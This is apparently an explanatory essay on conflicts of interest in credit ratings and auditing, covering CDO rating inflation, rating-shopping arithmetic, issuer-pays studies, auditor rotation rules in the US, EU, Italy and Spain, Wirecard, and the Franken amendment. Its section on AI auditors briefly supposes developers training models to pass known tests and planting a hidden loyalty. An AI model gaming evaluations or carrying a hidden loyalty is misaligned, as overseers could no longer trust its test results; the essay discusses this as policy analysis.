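Regulators had written credit ratings into the law. The ratings of a bank's investments helped determine how much capital it had to hold against losses, and some pension funds could not buy anything below investment grade. A high rating therefore gave the seller more customers. Some investors also had reason to welcome a generous rating, whether or not they believed it, because it eased the regulatory requirements they faced.

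*Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2009) describes how a bank obtained a credit rating for a collateralized debt obligation (CDO). The agencies let banks use their rating software for free, so the people designing a CDO often knew the likely result before they asked for a rating. The bank then sent an outline of the deal to one or more agencies. It had often not yet bought all the assets, so the analysts assessed the pool it expected to have. The bank and the agency could argue over the assumptions, and the bank could change the size of the tranches if the preliminary rating fell short. If they still disagreed, the bank could pay a small fee to break the contract and use another agency's rating.

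The prospectus usually made certain minimum ratings a condition of the sale, so an agency that insisted on a lower rating could lose most of its fee. Investors would not necessarily learn that it had objected.

Banks designing CDOs had more room to influence their ratings than issuers of ordinary corporate bonds. A company that wants a better rating has to become safer or persuade the analysts that it already is, whereas a bank could rearrange a CDO until the rating software gave the rating the bank wanted. Even an unbiased model will give ratings that are too high when used this way, because a bank that tries many combinations of assets will tend to settle on those whose risks the model underestimates.

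### The downgrades

Revenues at the three agencies rose from less than $3 billion in 2002 to more than $6 billion in 2007, and most of the increase came from complex securities. In 2006, Moody's gave its top grade to 9,029 mortgage securities, or about 36 every working day. Phil Angelides, who chaired the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, called Moody's "a Triple-A factory", according to Inside Mortgage Finance's *Moody’s Faulted for Chasing Market Share* (2010).

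House prices stopped rising, and borrowers who had counted on refinancing their loans began to default. In July 2007, within days of each other, Moody's and S&P downgraded hundreds of securities backed by subprime mortgages, which are loans to borrowers with weak credit. Moody's downgraded almost 1,500 CDO securities in the last three months of the year. On one day in January 2008, S&P downgraded or put under review more than 6,300 mortgage securities and 1,900 CDOs. The Senate report found that the mass downgrades helped cause the collapse of the market for subprime securities and damaged financial firms around the world.

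AAA is supposed to mark the safest investments, but by April 2010 the agencies had cut to junk 93% of the AAA subprime securities issued in 2006 and 91% of those issued in 2007. The figure was 97% for securities backed by "option" mortgages, which let borrowers pay so little each month that their debt grew. These ratings had turned out to be wrong, but the percentages do not measure how much money investors lost, because a downgrade is a change of opinion.

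Vertical ABS CDO 2007-1 failed unusually fast. The Swiss bank UBS asked Moody's and S&P to rate the deal in early 2007, but did not cooperate with their analysts. An S&P analyst complained to colleagues about the bank's behaviour and added that the deal was unlikely to perform. Both agencies still rated its top four tranches AAA in April. They downgraded it six months later, and it collapsed.

### Market share inside the agencies

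Former analysts told the subcommittee that Moody's had been academic in outlook and conservative in its ratings until about 2000. They blamed the change on Brian Clarkson, later the company's president, who ran part of the structured finance business that rated these pooled securities. Under him, they said, Moody's focused more on market share and on "servicing the client", meaning the investment banks.

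Richard Michalek, a senior analyst, testified that Clarkson had asked the banks which analysts they found difficult. They named Michalek, among others, for making too many comments on deal documents. According to Michalek, Clarkson said he had already had to fire another analyst after clients complained, and asked Michalek to convince him not to fire Michalek too. Enron had put similar pressure on Andersen by complaining about Carl Bass.

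*Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* also quotes Eric Kolchinsky, who helped run Moody's subprime CDO rating business. He testified that managers had to justify the deals they missed even if their market share fell by only a few points. In early October 2007, while Moody's was downgrading CDOs every day, someone emailed these managers to ask whether they should worry that their share of deals had fallen to 94%, from more than 98% in earlier quarters.

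S&P's staff worried about losing deals too. In a May 2004 email, published as a hearing exhibit by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, an employee reported that S&P had lost a "huge" mortgage deal to Moody's because of its rating criteria. That year S&P managers planned a meeting to discuss adjusting their criteria for CDOs of real estate assets, citing the "ongoing threat of losing deals". Another S&P employee complained that the company could have released a new version of its mortgage model months earlier if staff had not had to "massage" the numbers for riskier loans "to preserve market share".

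S&P eventually tightened that model. From July 2006, it required 40% more protection against losses for BBB subprime securities, but it did not apply the new standard to securities it had already rated. Moody's did the same when it strengthened its own model. Levin argued that retesting the old securities would probably have led to downgrades and angered clients.

Some of the failures seem to have come more from haste than favouritism. Moody's and S&P were both short of staff despite record profits, and bankers wanted ratings within days. In January 2007 an S&P analyst asked colleagues whether a deal needed special care because its loans came from Fremont, a lender whose borrowers were often behind on their payments. A colleague replied that they treated Fremont's loans like any others. Both agencies rated five of the deal's tranches AAA, and all five later fell to junk. But understaffing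 was partly connected to the conflict of interest, since an agency that insisted on more time could lose the job to one that did not.

Like Andersen, the agencies had a lot to lose. Between January 2007 and January 2009, shares in Moody's and in S&P's parent company fell by nearly 70%. Under DeAngelo's theory, the prospect of such a loss should have made them strict. But the threat was weaker than it looks in hindsight. Investors could not then sue an agency even for a reckless rating, so Moody's and S&P were dropped from a hedge fund's lawsuit over the Vertical deal. The people arranging the deals also expected to have moved on by the time the securities failed. One former analyst recalled a banker answering his questions with "IBG-YBG", meaning "I'll be gone, you'll be gone".

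An agency that held out alone for stricter ratings would have lost fees straight away without keeping bad securities off the market, because the bank could go to another agency. Ray McDaniel, the chief executive of Moody's, told employees in 2007 that Fitch and S&P "went nuts" in 2004 and 2005 and rated everything investment grade, though he had an obvious interest in blaming competitors.

These emails and recollections show that the pressure was real, but not how much it changed the average rating. Some are also less damning when read in full. A banker at Merrill Lynch agreed to a higher fee on the assumption that Moody's would look for "some middle ground" on the ratings. The day before its hearing, the subcommittee discovered a longer version of the exchange, in which Moody's told the bank that its analysis was independent of the fee. S&P's president told Congress in 2008 that the Securities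 and Exchange Commission had examined the company and found no evidence that it had lowered its standards to please issuers. Griffin and Tang accepted in 2009 that the evidence of mishandling consisted mostly of a few embarrassing emails out of more than two million.

### How honest agencies can produce inflated ratings

Ratings could have been too high even if no analyst had ever given in to a client. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009) wanted to explain why the bias appeared so late, since issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s and upgrades had been more common than downgrades until shortly before the crisis. In their model, every agency makes an honest, unbiased forecast of a security's value, but the forecasts contain errors. The issuer can ask several agencies for a preliminary rating, then pay for and publish only the best, a practice called rating shopping.

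The size of the resulting bias is easy to calculate in a simple case. Suppose each agency's estimate equals the security's true quality plus a random error. The errors are independent and follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation, or typical size, of *σ*.

The higher of two estimates equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average is unbiased, so all the bias comes from the gap. The difference between two independent errors has a standard deviation of √2 × *σ*, and the average size of a normal variable, ignoring its sign, is √(2/π) times its standard deviation. Multiplying these gives an average gap of 2*σ*/√π, or about 1.13*σ*. The better of two honest ratings is therefore too high by half of that:

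*σ*/√π ≈ 0.56*σ*

With three agencies, the distance from the highest estimate to the lowest equals half the sum of the three gaps between pairs, which averages 3*σ*/√π. The errors are symmetrical, so the highest lies on average half that distance above the truth:

3*σ*/(2√π) ≈ 0.85*σ*

Shopping also makes false clearances more likely. Take a security whose true quality is one standard deviation below what AAA requires.

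| Agencies asked | Average error of the best rating | Chance that at least one gives AAA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 16% |
| 2 | 0.56*σ* | 29% |
| 3 | 0.85*σ* | 40% |

The bias grows in proportion to *σ*, which is how Skreta and Veldkamp explain the timing. When a security is simple, the agencies nearly agree, and the issuer gains little from getting several ratings. As securities become more complex, the estimates spread out and the most favorable one moves further from the truth. Suppose a pool of mortgages will lose 5% of its value on average, and each agency's estimate of the loss has a standard deviation of one percentage point. An issuer that picks the lowest of three estimates can expect to publish about 4.2%. If complexity triples the standard deviation, the published estimate falls to about 2.5%, half the true figure, even though the agencies are as honest as before.

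Investors could allow for this if they knew how many agencies the bank had asked, but the bank did not have to publish the ratings it rejected. Investors could also insist on a AAA rating from two agencies. If the bank can ask three agencies, the second most favorable estimate decides the outcome, and its average error is zero.

The calculation assumes that the agencies make independent mistakes. In practice they use similar data and methods, so their errors are correlated and their ratings differ less. With a correlation of 0.75, the bias from shopping is half as large as it would be with independent errors. But any mistake that all the agencies share remains in the published rating, however many agencies the issuer consults.

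The bias in this model arises because the bank chooses which rating to publish, not because it pays for it. A developer that commissioned three private evaluations of an AI system and published the most favourable would gain the same advantage, even if all three evaluators were honest and unpaid. A plan for a board to assign raters to deals would address this problem, but paying raters from a central fund would not if the bank still chose among them.

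### What changed when issuers began to pay

The effect of issuer payment on ratings is hard to measure because almost every modern rating comes from an agency that issuers pay. The 1970s allow a comparison because Moody's began charging companies for rating their bonds in 1970, while S&P kept charging investors until July 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2011), in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?*, compared the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds issued between 1971 and 1978.

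While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. They rose by an average of about 20% of a rating category, as if one bond in five had moved up a full category. This increase lowered the interest rate on a bond by about 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year at 1974 prices.

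Since both agencies rated the same bonds, a change in the economy or in the companies cannot easily explain why S&P moved towards Moody's. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in larger fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. A conflict of interest is the more convincing explanation for this pattern. S&P might instead have used the new income to hire better analysts, whose more accurate ratings happened to be higher, but there is no reason better analysis would have raised the ratings of those bonds alone. The fall in interest rates also suggests that investors did not fully discount ratings that issuers had paid for.

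The effect was modest, and the study concerns ordinary corporate bonds three decades before the crisis. Griffin and Tang found much larger distortions in CDOs. They obtained data on 916 CDOs issued between 1997 and 2007, including results from one major agency's rating model. For each deal, they compared the share the model would have rated AAA with the share the agency actually rated AAA, and called the difference an adjustment.

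The researchers first checked the rating agency's model against their own standard simulation. The results agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82, although the researchers lacked details of the individual assets. The correlation between the model's results and the agency's final decisions was only 0.49. Of the agency's adjustments to the model's results, 84% favoured the issuer. On average, the adjustments raised the AAA share of a deal by 12.1 percentage points.

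The agency made the largest adjustments to the deals that looked worst. In the fifth of CDOs with the lowest AAA shares, the model would have given AAA to 42.6% of the deal, and the agency raised this to 69.4%. In the fifth with the highest shares, the agency added almost nothing to the model's 85.3%. As a result, deals with very different risks had AAA tranches of fairly similar size.

Analysts are supposed to use judgement and may know things that a model leaves out, so Griffin and Tang tested whether experienced managers, insurance or other protections could explain the adjustments, and found that they could not. CDOs with larger adjustments also had more downgrades later, whereas they should have done no worse than others if the analysts had been correcting real errors in the model. In the version of the paper published in 2012, Griffin and Tang add that the adjustments enlarged AAA tranches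 by growing amounts over time.

The agency also departed from its published standard for how rarely a AAA security should default. Only 1.4% of the AAA CDO tranches issued before April 2007 met it, and more than 90% met only the weaker standard for AA. The researchers estimate that these tranches would have earned a BBB on average if the agency had followed both its model and its standard. The difference was worth about $86 billion across the 916 deals.

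Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and did not observe what the banks paid for each rating. Their results show that judgement raised the ratings and made them less accurate, but not that fees were the cause. *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of CDOs rated before the crisis, comes closer to identifying a motive. It examines whether banks picked the most lenient of several honest ratings, or whether agencies changed their ratings to keep the business, which it calls catering.

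Tranches rated AAA by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than tranches with only one AAA rating, although investors paid more for dual ratings, evidently because they thought them safer. If shopping were the whole explanation, the dual-rated tranches should have been safer, because two honest agencies had approved them. The agencies also disagreed considerably about the assets and their correlations, yet typically gave AAA ratings to tranches of identical size. An agency was more generous than its own model when its competitor had made more lenient assumptions. This is hard to explain unless the agencies were responding to each other.

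Ratings shopping probably contributed as well. Among CDOs made from asset-backed securities, tranches with a single rating were more likely to have been downgraded by January 2008, which is the pattern shopping should produce. Shopping and catering are compatible explanations, because an agency had reason to cater to a bank that might otherwise go to a competitor.

### Two kinds of competitor

Before the crisis, lawmakers and regulators often called for more competition in the credit rating market, which Moody's and S&P dominated. Competition usually improves a product, but it might not make ratings more accurate, because the customer was the issuer, who might prefer a high rating to an accurate one.

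Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, studied the growth of Fitch, which issuers also paid, into a serious third competitor. As Fitch grew, ratings from Moody's and S&P became higher, worse at predicting default, and less closely related to the interest rates that investors demanded, which reflect investors' view of the risk. This fits the arithmetic of ratings shopping, in which a third agency raises the bias by half, and the agencies' emails about threats to their market share. It also counts against the idea that a strong reputation protects quality under competition, because Moody's and S&P had the best-known names in the business.

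*Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?* (Xia, 2014) found the opposite effect when the competitor was paid by investors. Egan-Jones Ratings, a small investor-paid agency, began covering different companies at different times, so Xia could compare S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones arrived. S&P's ratings became more responsive to credit risk, and its rating changes carried more information.

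A plausible explanation for Xia's result is that Egan-Jones gave investors a second opinion, which made it easier to notice when S&P's rating was too generous. Egan-Jones did not take fees from S&P by offering issuers a better grade. In DeAngelo's inequality, it raised the chance of exposure, whereas Fitch raised the chance of losing a client. However, Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover. If it chose companies that were attracting more investor attention, S&P might have started to watch them more carefully anyway.

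### The defence of issuer-pays

The Progressive Policy Institute (PPI), a think tank, compared issuer-pays with investor-paid and government-sponsored ratings and concluded that issuer-pays gives investors the stronger and less biased signal. It points out that the agencies' ratings still ranked mortgage securities and CDOs correctly during the crisis, in that higher-rated securities defaulted less often over ten years. This is good evidence that the ratings had some value.

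Ratings can rank securities in the right order and still be too high. An agency that raised every grade by two steps would preserve the order but mislead investors about the risk. The level mattered especially for mortgage securities because regulations depended on whether a security had reached a particular grade. The ranking was also weaker within the top grade. Griffin and Tang found that CDOs with larger adjustments did worse, although investors saw the same AAA rating on all of them.

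The agencies argued in their defence that almost everyone had misjudged the housing market, including, as S&P's president told Congress, homeowners, regulators and investors. Some evidence supports this. In 2004 the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures American bank deposits, warned that risky borrowers might default but thought a nationwide plunge in house prices was unlikely. Lenders had also changed their loans so quickly that nobody had long records of how the new ones performed. An honest agency using the best available data would probably have rated many of these securities AAA and had to downgrade them later.

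This is a serious objection to treating the downgrades as proof of corruption. Bad luck, bad models and bad incentives all contributed to the figure of more than 90%, and their effects cannot be separated from that figure alone. The defence is weaker against evidence that compares the agencies with their own standards. A mistaken forecast of house prices does not explain why an agency raised ratings above its own model's results, why it raised them more when a competitor was lenient, or why S&P's corporate ratings rose in the 1970s.

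The agencies also knew more than the defence implies. Moody's began publishing warnings about the mortgage market in July 2003. In September 2005, S&P published a report on who would suffer if the housing market turned. A year later, S&P employees who evaluated mortgage companies were exchanging articles about "nightmare mortgages", and one of them wrote that another banking crisis might be coming. The agencies could not know when prices would fall or how far, but neither had much financial incentive to lower its ratings in response to these worries.

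Another argument for issuer-pays is that the alternatives have conflicts too. A bank can hold less capital against a highly rated bond, so it benefits when the bonds it owns are rated highly. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, tended to upgrade bonds that paid higher interest, as investors would want if they were looking for high returns on bonds that still satisfied the regulations. Fazeli concludes that rules based on ratings encourage inflated ratings no matter who pays. If so, part of the problem before 2008 was how regulators used ratings, and changing who paid would not have removed it.

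Investor-paid ratings are not clearly more accurate than issuer-paid ones. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared corporate bond ratings from Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, with those from three issuer-paid agencies. S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and at best equally accurate. Egan-Jones updated its ratings more often and made fewer downgrades of several steps at once. Since issuers pay both S&P and Fitch, the differences between them show that the source of an agency's income does not alone determine the quality of its ratings.

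These results are consistent with Jiang and colleagues' finding that one agency became more lenient when it changed who paid it. An agency with more staff and better information can be more accurate than a smaller competitor despite such a bias. But the results weaken the case for replacing issuer-pays with investor-pays, especially since investors still have the free-rider problem that made issuers the natural customers. Xia's finding supports the more limited step of keeping at least one competent agency in the market that issuers neither choose nor pay. Regulators could do that without banning issuer-paid ratings, but they would need to find someone willing to fund that agency.

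## Forcing companies to change auditors

An investor-paid agency such as Egan-Jones can rate a bond without the issuer's consent, but an auditor needs access to the company's records. Regulators who wanted to weaken the ties between auditors and their clients have therefore often tried to limit how long they work together. Rotation rules require a company to change either the partners who run its audit or the whole audit firm after a fixed number of years.

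### How a deadline changes the auditor's incentives

In DeAngelo's account, an auditor keeps quiet to protect the profit it expects from a client in later years. A fixed end date reduces that profit. In the earlier example, reporting a problem carried an 80% chance of losing a client worth $30 million, and silence cost $10 million on average. Suppose the $30 million arrives as $3 million a year for ten years, after which the auditor has to leave. With five years left, reporting costs the auditor $12 million on average, so it still does better to stay silent. With four years left, reporting costs $9.6 million on average, so it does better to report the problem.

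In this example, the deadline changes the auditor's behaviour only in the last four years of ten. Even then, the auditor may hesitate in year eight to report a problem it let pass in year three, because the report would expose its own mistake.

The prospect of a successor could matter more, because a new firm has little reason to protect the competitor it replaced. If that prospect raised the chance of exposure from 5% to more than 12%, reporting would be cheaper in every year. The successor also has no earlier decisions to defend, which helps if auditors become lenient gradually, as Moore and his colleagues argued. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, mentions another advantage. Managers can learn to predict an auditor who uses the same methods every year, and can hide misstatements where that auditor does not look.

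Opponents of rotation answer that a new auditor knows the client least and may discover fewer breaches, which could cancel out any benefit from being more willing to report them. An auditor that must leave soon also has less reason to learn the client's business, and may move its best people to clients it can keep. Federsel cites an experiment in which audit partners put in less effort just before they rotated off a client, although stricter enforcement reduced the effect.

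Rotation also doesn't end the competition for clients. A firm that loses a tenth of its clients each year must win as many from its competitors to stay the same size, and the companies awarding those contracts may ask how accommodating it has been to other clients. Low-balling could also become more common, since more contracts would be open to bids.

### The American and European rules

The United States limits how long individual partners, but not firms, can audit the same company. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the SEC's *Strengthening the Commission's Requirements Regarding Auditor Independence* set limits of five or seven years for partners on the audit team, depending on their role. SEC staff guidance, reproduced by PwC (2003), applies the five-year limit to the lead partner and to the "concurring" partner, who reviews the lead partner's work.

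A new lead partner has no personal history with the client's managers and may depend less on that one client than Duncan did on Enron. But the new partner still shares in the same firm's profits and may have to embarrass a colleague to correct an old mistake.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 537/2014* (2014) limits the audit firm's term as well. It covers "public-interest entities", mainly listed companies, banks and insurers, and took effect in June 2016. Its preamble says that a maximum term is needed to address the "familiarity threat".

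| Who must rotate | Longest service | Gap before returning |
|---|---|---|
| US lead and concurring partners | 5 years | 5 years |
| Other US audit partners | 7 years | 2 years |
| US audit firms | No limit | None |
| EU key audit partners | 7 years | 3 years |
| EU audit firms | 10 years, with possible extensions | 4 years |

Accountancy Europe (2022), an association of accountants' professional bodies, explains that member states can shorten the ten-year limit. They can also let companies extend it to 20 years by holding a public tender, or to 24 by appointing a second firm to audit jointly with the first. In exceptional cases, a regulator can allow two more years. According to Mazars' *Europe's new experiment* (2017), an audit firm's account of the first year, Bulgaria chose a limit of seven years and Italy and Portugal chose nine. Five countries, including Ireland and the Netherlands,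 kept the ten-year limit without extensions, but most let an auditor stay for 20 years if it won a tender halfway through.

The regulation also phased in the limit slowly. An audit firm that had served a client for between 11 and 19 years in June 2014 could continue until 2023. Many of the longest relationships therefore ended only recently, and research on the rule's effects is still early.

A company forced to change auditors still chooses the new one. Its audit committee must normally recommend at least two candidates and say which it prefers, and shareholders vote on the appointment. But the company writes the selection criteria and can negotiate directly with the bidders.

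### Why the American proposal failed

American regulators have discussed rotating whole audit firms since the 1970s. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act required a study by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigates questions for Congress. In *Public Accounting Firms* (2003), the GAO weighed the possible gain in independence against the loss of the old auditor's knowledge of the company. The agency was fairly certain that rotation would raise costs but found the benefits harder to predict, according to the accounting news site IAS Plus.

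In August 2011 the PCAOB reopened the question with a concept release, a request for comments issued before the board drafts any rule. James Doty, the board's chairman, said that any serious discussion of audit quality had to consider "the fundamental conflict of the audit client paying the auditor". In *Issuance of a Concept Release on Auditor Independence and Audit Firm Rotation*, Doty (2011) presented rotation as a way to offset that conflict. The board asked whether a rule should apply only to the largest companies, or only to relationships longer than ten years.

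The Congressional Record's *Audit Integrity and Job Protection Act* (2013) records the House debate on a bill to forbid the PCAOB from requiring companies to rotate auditors. Robert Hurt, the bill's sponsor, said the board had received more than 700 comments on rotation, over 90% of them opposed. He cited the GAO's finding that a new auditor's first-year costs would be more than 20% higher than in later years. Maxine Waters, the senior Democrat on the financial services committee, added that many companies would have little choice of replacement because there were so few large firms, each with its own specialities.

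The House passed the bill 321 to 62, as the Journal of Accountancy reported. It would also have barred the PCAOB from requiring a company to use a particular audit firm, ruling out assigned auditors as well as mandatory rotation. The Senate never passed it, but the board dropped mandatory rotation anyway. Doty told the SEC in February 2014 that the board had no active project on term limits, according to NYSSCPA's *PCAOB chair says board won’t push on audit rotation*. *PCAOB Ends Mandatory Rotation Project*, a note by the law firm WilmerHale, lists companies, audit committees and accounting firms among the opponents.

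Their opposition is weak evidence about whether rotation works, since they would have borne the cost and inconvenience. The cost itself was a more serious objection. In *Competition in the Audit Market*, Gerakos and Syverson estimated that losing their preferred auditors would cost American companies $2.4 billion to $3.6 billion under a ten-year limit, and $4.3 billion to $5.5 billion under a four-year limit. Public companies paid $11 billion in total audit fees in 2010.

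These figures measure what an auditor is worth to the client beyond the fee. If a company values its auditor partly for its leniency, some of the company's loss from a forced change would be a gain for investors, but the estimate cannot show how much.

### Italy's experience

Italy has required listed companies to change their audit firms since 1975. In the period that researchers have studied most, an audit firm served a three-year term that the client could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years.

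Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, found that new auditors in Italy charged 16% less than otherwise expected in the first year but worked 17% more hours, so they earned about 28% less per hour. Their later fees were unusually high and more than made up for the discount, which is the pattern low-balling should produce. The quality of clients' reported earnings was also lower in the first three years after a change than in later years. The researchers concluded that Italy's experience did not support mandatory rotation.

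DeAngelo's theory suggests an explanation for the weak early years besides the obvious one, inexperience. An Italian auditor wanted to be reappointed after its first and second terms, but could not be reappointed after its third. *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality* (2014) therefore predicted that audits would be worse in the first two terms. Bocconi University in Milan reports that the best work did come in the last term, and notes that only a country with compulsory rotation can provide this test, because elsewhere an auditor can always hope for another year.

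Both explanations are probably partly true, and the Italian data cannot fully separate them, because an auditor in its last term also has six years of experience with the client. If inexperience is to blame, rotation does harm every time it replaces an auditor, but if the problem is the hope of reappointment, the mistake was making the terms renewable, and a single longer term would have worked better.

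Other Italian studies had mixed results. An older one, described in Accountancy Age's *Study backs fears over auditor rotation*, found that the stock market regulator was more likely to caution auditors in their first year with a company than in any later year. In Federsel's review, one study found that audit quality did not change when a client moved between the four largest firms, but improved when it moved between smaller ones. Another found that when Italy required both partners and firms to rotate, the gains came from changing the partner.

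### Spain's abandoned rule

Opponents of rotation have often cited Spain as a country that tried and abandoned it. In *Mandatory audit firm rotation in Spain*, Carrera, Gómez‐Aguilar and colleagues (2007) examined parliamentary hearings, financial newspapers and other documents and found that Spain had never enforced its rule. The legislators who repealed it made no evident reference to how Spanish audits had gone. While people abroad were citing Spain's rejection of rotation, Spanish parties and regulators were debating whether to bring it back.

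For a few years, Spanish auditors had reason to expect they would have to leave their clients. Ruiz-Barbadillo, Gómez-Aguilar and Carrera (2009), in *Does mandatory audit firms rotation enhance auditor independence?*, used this period to test whether a known end date makes auditors bolder. They looked at going-concern warnings, which managers dislike and which an auditor afraid of dismissal might hold back. According to Federsel, auditors were no more likely to issue such a warning when they expected rotation.

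This is evidence that a deadline alone is not enough. But the test is limited, because no successor ever checked the old auditor's work, and auditors who doubted that the government would enforce the law had little reason to change their behaviour.

### What the European rule has changed

Since the European reform, auditors of public-interest entities have had to describe "key audit matters", the issues that needed the most attention in the audit. These descriptions give outsiders a rare view of what an auditor focused on. Federsel compared them from year to year, using 6,103 annual observations of non-financial companies in 29 European countries between 2018 and 2022.

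The list of issues changed considerably when a company changed its audit firm, but stayed almost the same when only the partner changed, perhaps because the firm's methods and most of the team remained. Compulsory and voluntary changes of firm had similar effects, which appeared only in the year of the change.

This supports the claim that a new firm takes a fresh look, but does not show that it finds more errors. A firm may emphasise different issues because it uses a different checklist. The finding also seems to conflict with the Italian evidence that the partner matters more, though the two studies measure different things. Partners may influence how firmly an auditor resists a client's figures, while the firm's methods influence which figures the auditor examines.

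Evidence on audit quality is less clear. Federsel describes a 2023 study of Germany by Friedrich and colleagues, who found fewer signs of manipulated earnings in the first-year audits of smaller public companies. They suggested auditors worked harder to build a reputation because forced rotation would soon put many other clients on the market. If they are right, competition for future contracts can encourage good work, at least when the companies awarding them value it.

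Mnif and Bouassida (2026) compared accruals at listed European companies before and after the reform. EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?*, a summary by an EU-funded research project, reports that signs of manipulation fell overall, but that companies with longer-serving auditors had fewer of them. EUTRUST says the second finding contradicts the case for rotation. That goes too far, because companies with honest accounts may have less reason to replace their auditors. The overall improvement is equally weak evidence for rotation, because the reform also restricted consulting, strengthened audit committees and expanded the auditor's report.

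Audit committees are also undecided about rotation. In a survey for the European Commission's *Joint Report on developments in the EU market for statutory audit services* (2024), 12% of the committees that had changed auditors rated its effect positive and 22% neutral. Half said it was too early to judge or that they had not assessed it.

Fees seem to have responded much as they did in Italy. *Implementing mandatory audit firm rotation* (2024), a study of Spain under the new European rule, found that companies changed audit firms significantly more often and that incoming firms offered large discounts. Incoming firms had also done this before the reform, so rotation seems to have made low-balling more frequent. Companies also spent less on other services from their auditors, especially after a voluntary change.

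European lawmakers hoped that rotation would help smaller firms compete with the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC). The Big Four's share of public-interest audits fell from 70% in 2018 to 59% in 2021, and their share of the revenue from those audits fell from 92% to 86%. Part of the fall reflects Brexit, because the 2018 figures include the United Kingdom and the 2021 figures do not.

*Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* (2026) addresses this problem by comparing the companies covered by the rule with exempt European companies, with the United States, which considered rotation and rejected it, and with Italy, which already had it. It estimates that the reduction in concentration was limited or absent. *A decade of EU audit reform* (Thomadakis, 2025) also describes persistent concentration, along with a significant decline in the number of auditors and audit firms.

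The way companies hold tenders may help explain this. The Commission found that 87% sent their tender documents only to firms they had selected, and about a quarter of those companies approached only the Big Four. A rule that makes a company leave one large firm still lets it choose another.

### Wirecard and EY

Germany had allowed the 20-year extension until the collapse of Wirecard, a payments company that had joined the country's main share index in 2018. EY approved Wirecard's accounts every year from 2009 to 2018. In June 2020, EY refused to sign the 2019 accounts because it could not confirm €1.9 billion that Wirecard claimed to hold in bank accounts in Asia. Wirecard admitted that the money probably did not exist and filed for insolvency within days.

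Familiarity may be part of the explanation. The Financial Times reported that EY went more than three years without asking a Singapore bank directly whether it held the large sums Wirecard claimed to have there. EY relied instead on documents from Wirecard and a trustee. A new firm might have insisted on asking the bank.

Another firm got further than EY. In October 2019 Wirecard's supervisory board hired KPMG to investigate the newspaper's allegations, and six months later KPMG reported that it could not verify much of the company's Asian business. KPMG's task was easier than an ordinary audit because it had specific allegations to check. But Wirecard had chosen and paid KPMG too, so KPMG's main advantages over EY were a fresh start and a reason for suspicion.

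The German parliament responded with a law that took effect in July 2021. It abolished the extensions beyond ten years, cut the limit for key partners from seven years to five, and made auditors liable for larger sums. In 2023 the German audit regulator fined EY €500,000 and barred it for two years from accepting new public-interest audit clients.

In DeAngelo's inequality, higher liability means that an auditor stands to lose more by staying silent. The stricter rotation rule is harder to defend as a response to this case, because a ten-year limit would still have let EY approve all ten sets of accounts. EY had also changed the partners on the audit during that decade. Limiting the firm to five or six years might have brought in a new auditor while the fraud was smaller, but Germany did not adopt such a limit. According to Forvis Mazars' *Audit supervision* (2026), the European Commission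 consulted on audit supervision in April 2026 and was considering a proposal to make national supervisors work more alike.

### Rotation among a handful of AI auditors

Mandatory rotation limits how long an auditor depends on one client, but the client still chooses and pays each auditor, and it chooses more often. When a company drops its auditor voluntarily, investors may ask whether the two disagreed, but they have no reason to ask when the law requires the change. The company can then quietly pick a more lenient successor.

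Forcing developers to change AI auditors might not end the auditors' dependence on them, because so few bodies can examine an advanced AI model. If a developer had to change auditors every three years and only two bodies could do the work, each could expect to return three years after leaving, so even in its final year it would have a reason to avoid offending the developer. Adding Europe's four-year gap before an auditor can return would not solve the problem, because neither body would be eligible in the seventh year. More auditors would help, but each would still need invitations from the same few developers.

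Learning about a new client would also be a greater burden in AI auditing. A small evaluator such as METR has far fewer people to move between clients than a large audit firm. Each new auditor would have to negotiate access, arrange secure handling of confidential material and learn how the developer trains and tests its models. If AI audits are also weakest at the start of an engagement, a developer could release several models before its new auditor became fully effective.

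On the other hand, a fresh look may be more valuable in AI than in accounting. A developer that knows which tests its auditor uses could train a model to pass them, and someone planting a hidden loyalty would try to do so. Federsel's results suggest that replacing the organisation would change what the auditor examines much more than replacing the team leader would. A transition period in which both the old and new auditors had access could preserve some of the old auditor's knowledge, but it would mean paying for two teams.

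The Italian evidence somewhat supports giving an AI auditor a fixed, non-renewable term that is long enough to learn the developer's systems. The developer could not then reward a mild report with another term. But if the developer chose the successor, it could wait for a strict auditor's term to end and appoint a more lenient one.

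## Letting someone else choose the auditor

Rotation ends an auditor's relationship with its client, but the client picks the replacement. Under assignment, someone other than the client chooses the auditor. The U.S. Senate voted for assignment of credit ratings in 2010, and South Korea has applied it to company audits since 2019. The best evidence on assignment comes from a randomised experiment with pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

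### The Franken amendment

In May 2010 the Senate was debating the bill that became the Dodd-Frank Act, the main American reform after the financial crisis. Senator Al Franken, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed that banks no longer choose which agency gave the first rating to a structured bond, such as a mortgage security or CDO. The Congressional Record's *Restoring American Financial Stability Act of 2010* (2010) describes his amendment as instructing the SEC to establish a self-regulatory organisation that would assign the agencies.

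The SEC would have had 180 days to set up this body, the Credit Rating Agency Board. Vote Smart's *Credit Rating Agency Board* says the board would have had to consider several ways of choosing agencies, including a lottery and a rotating list, and that issuers could not have asked for a particular agency. DS News reported that investors would have held most of the seats, alongside representatives of issuers and rating agencies and at least one independent member. According to MinnPost (2010), the board could also have used a partly random formula that gave more work to agencies with better records.

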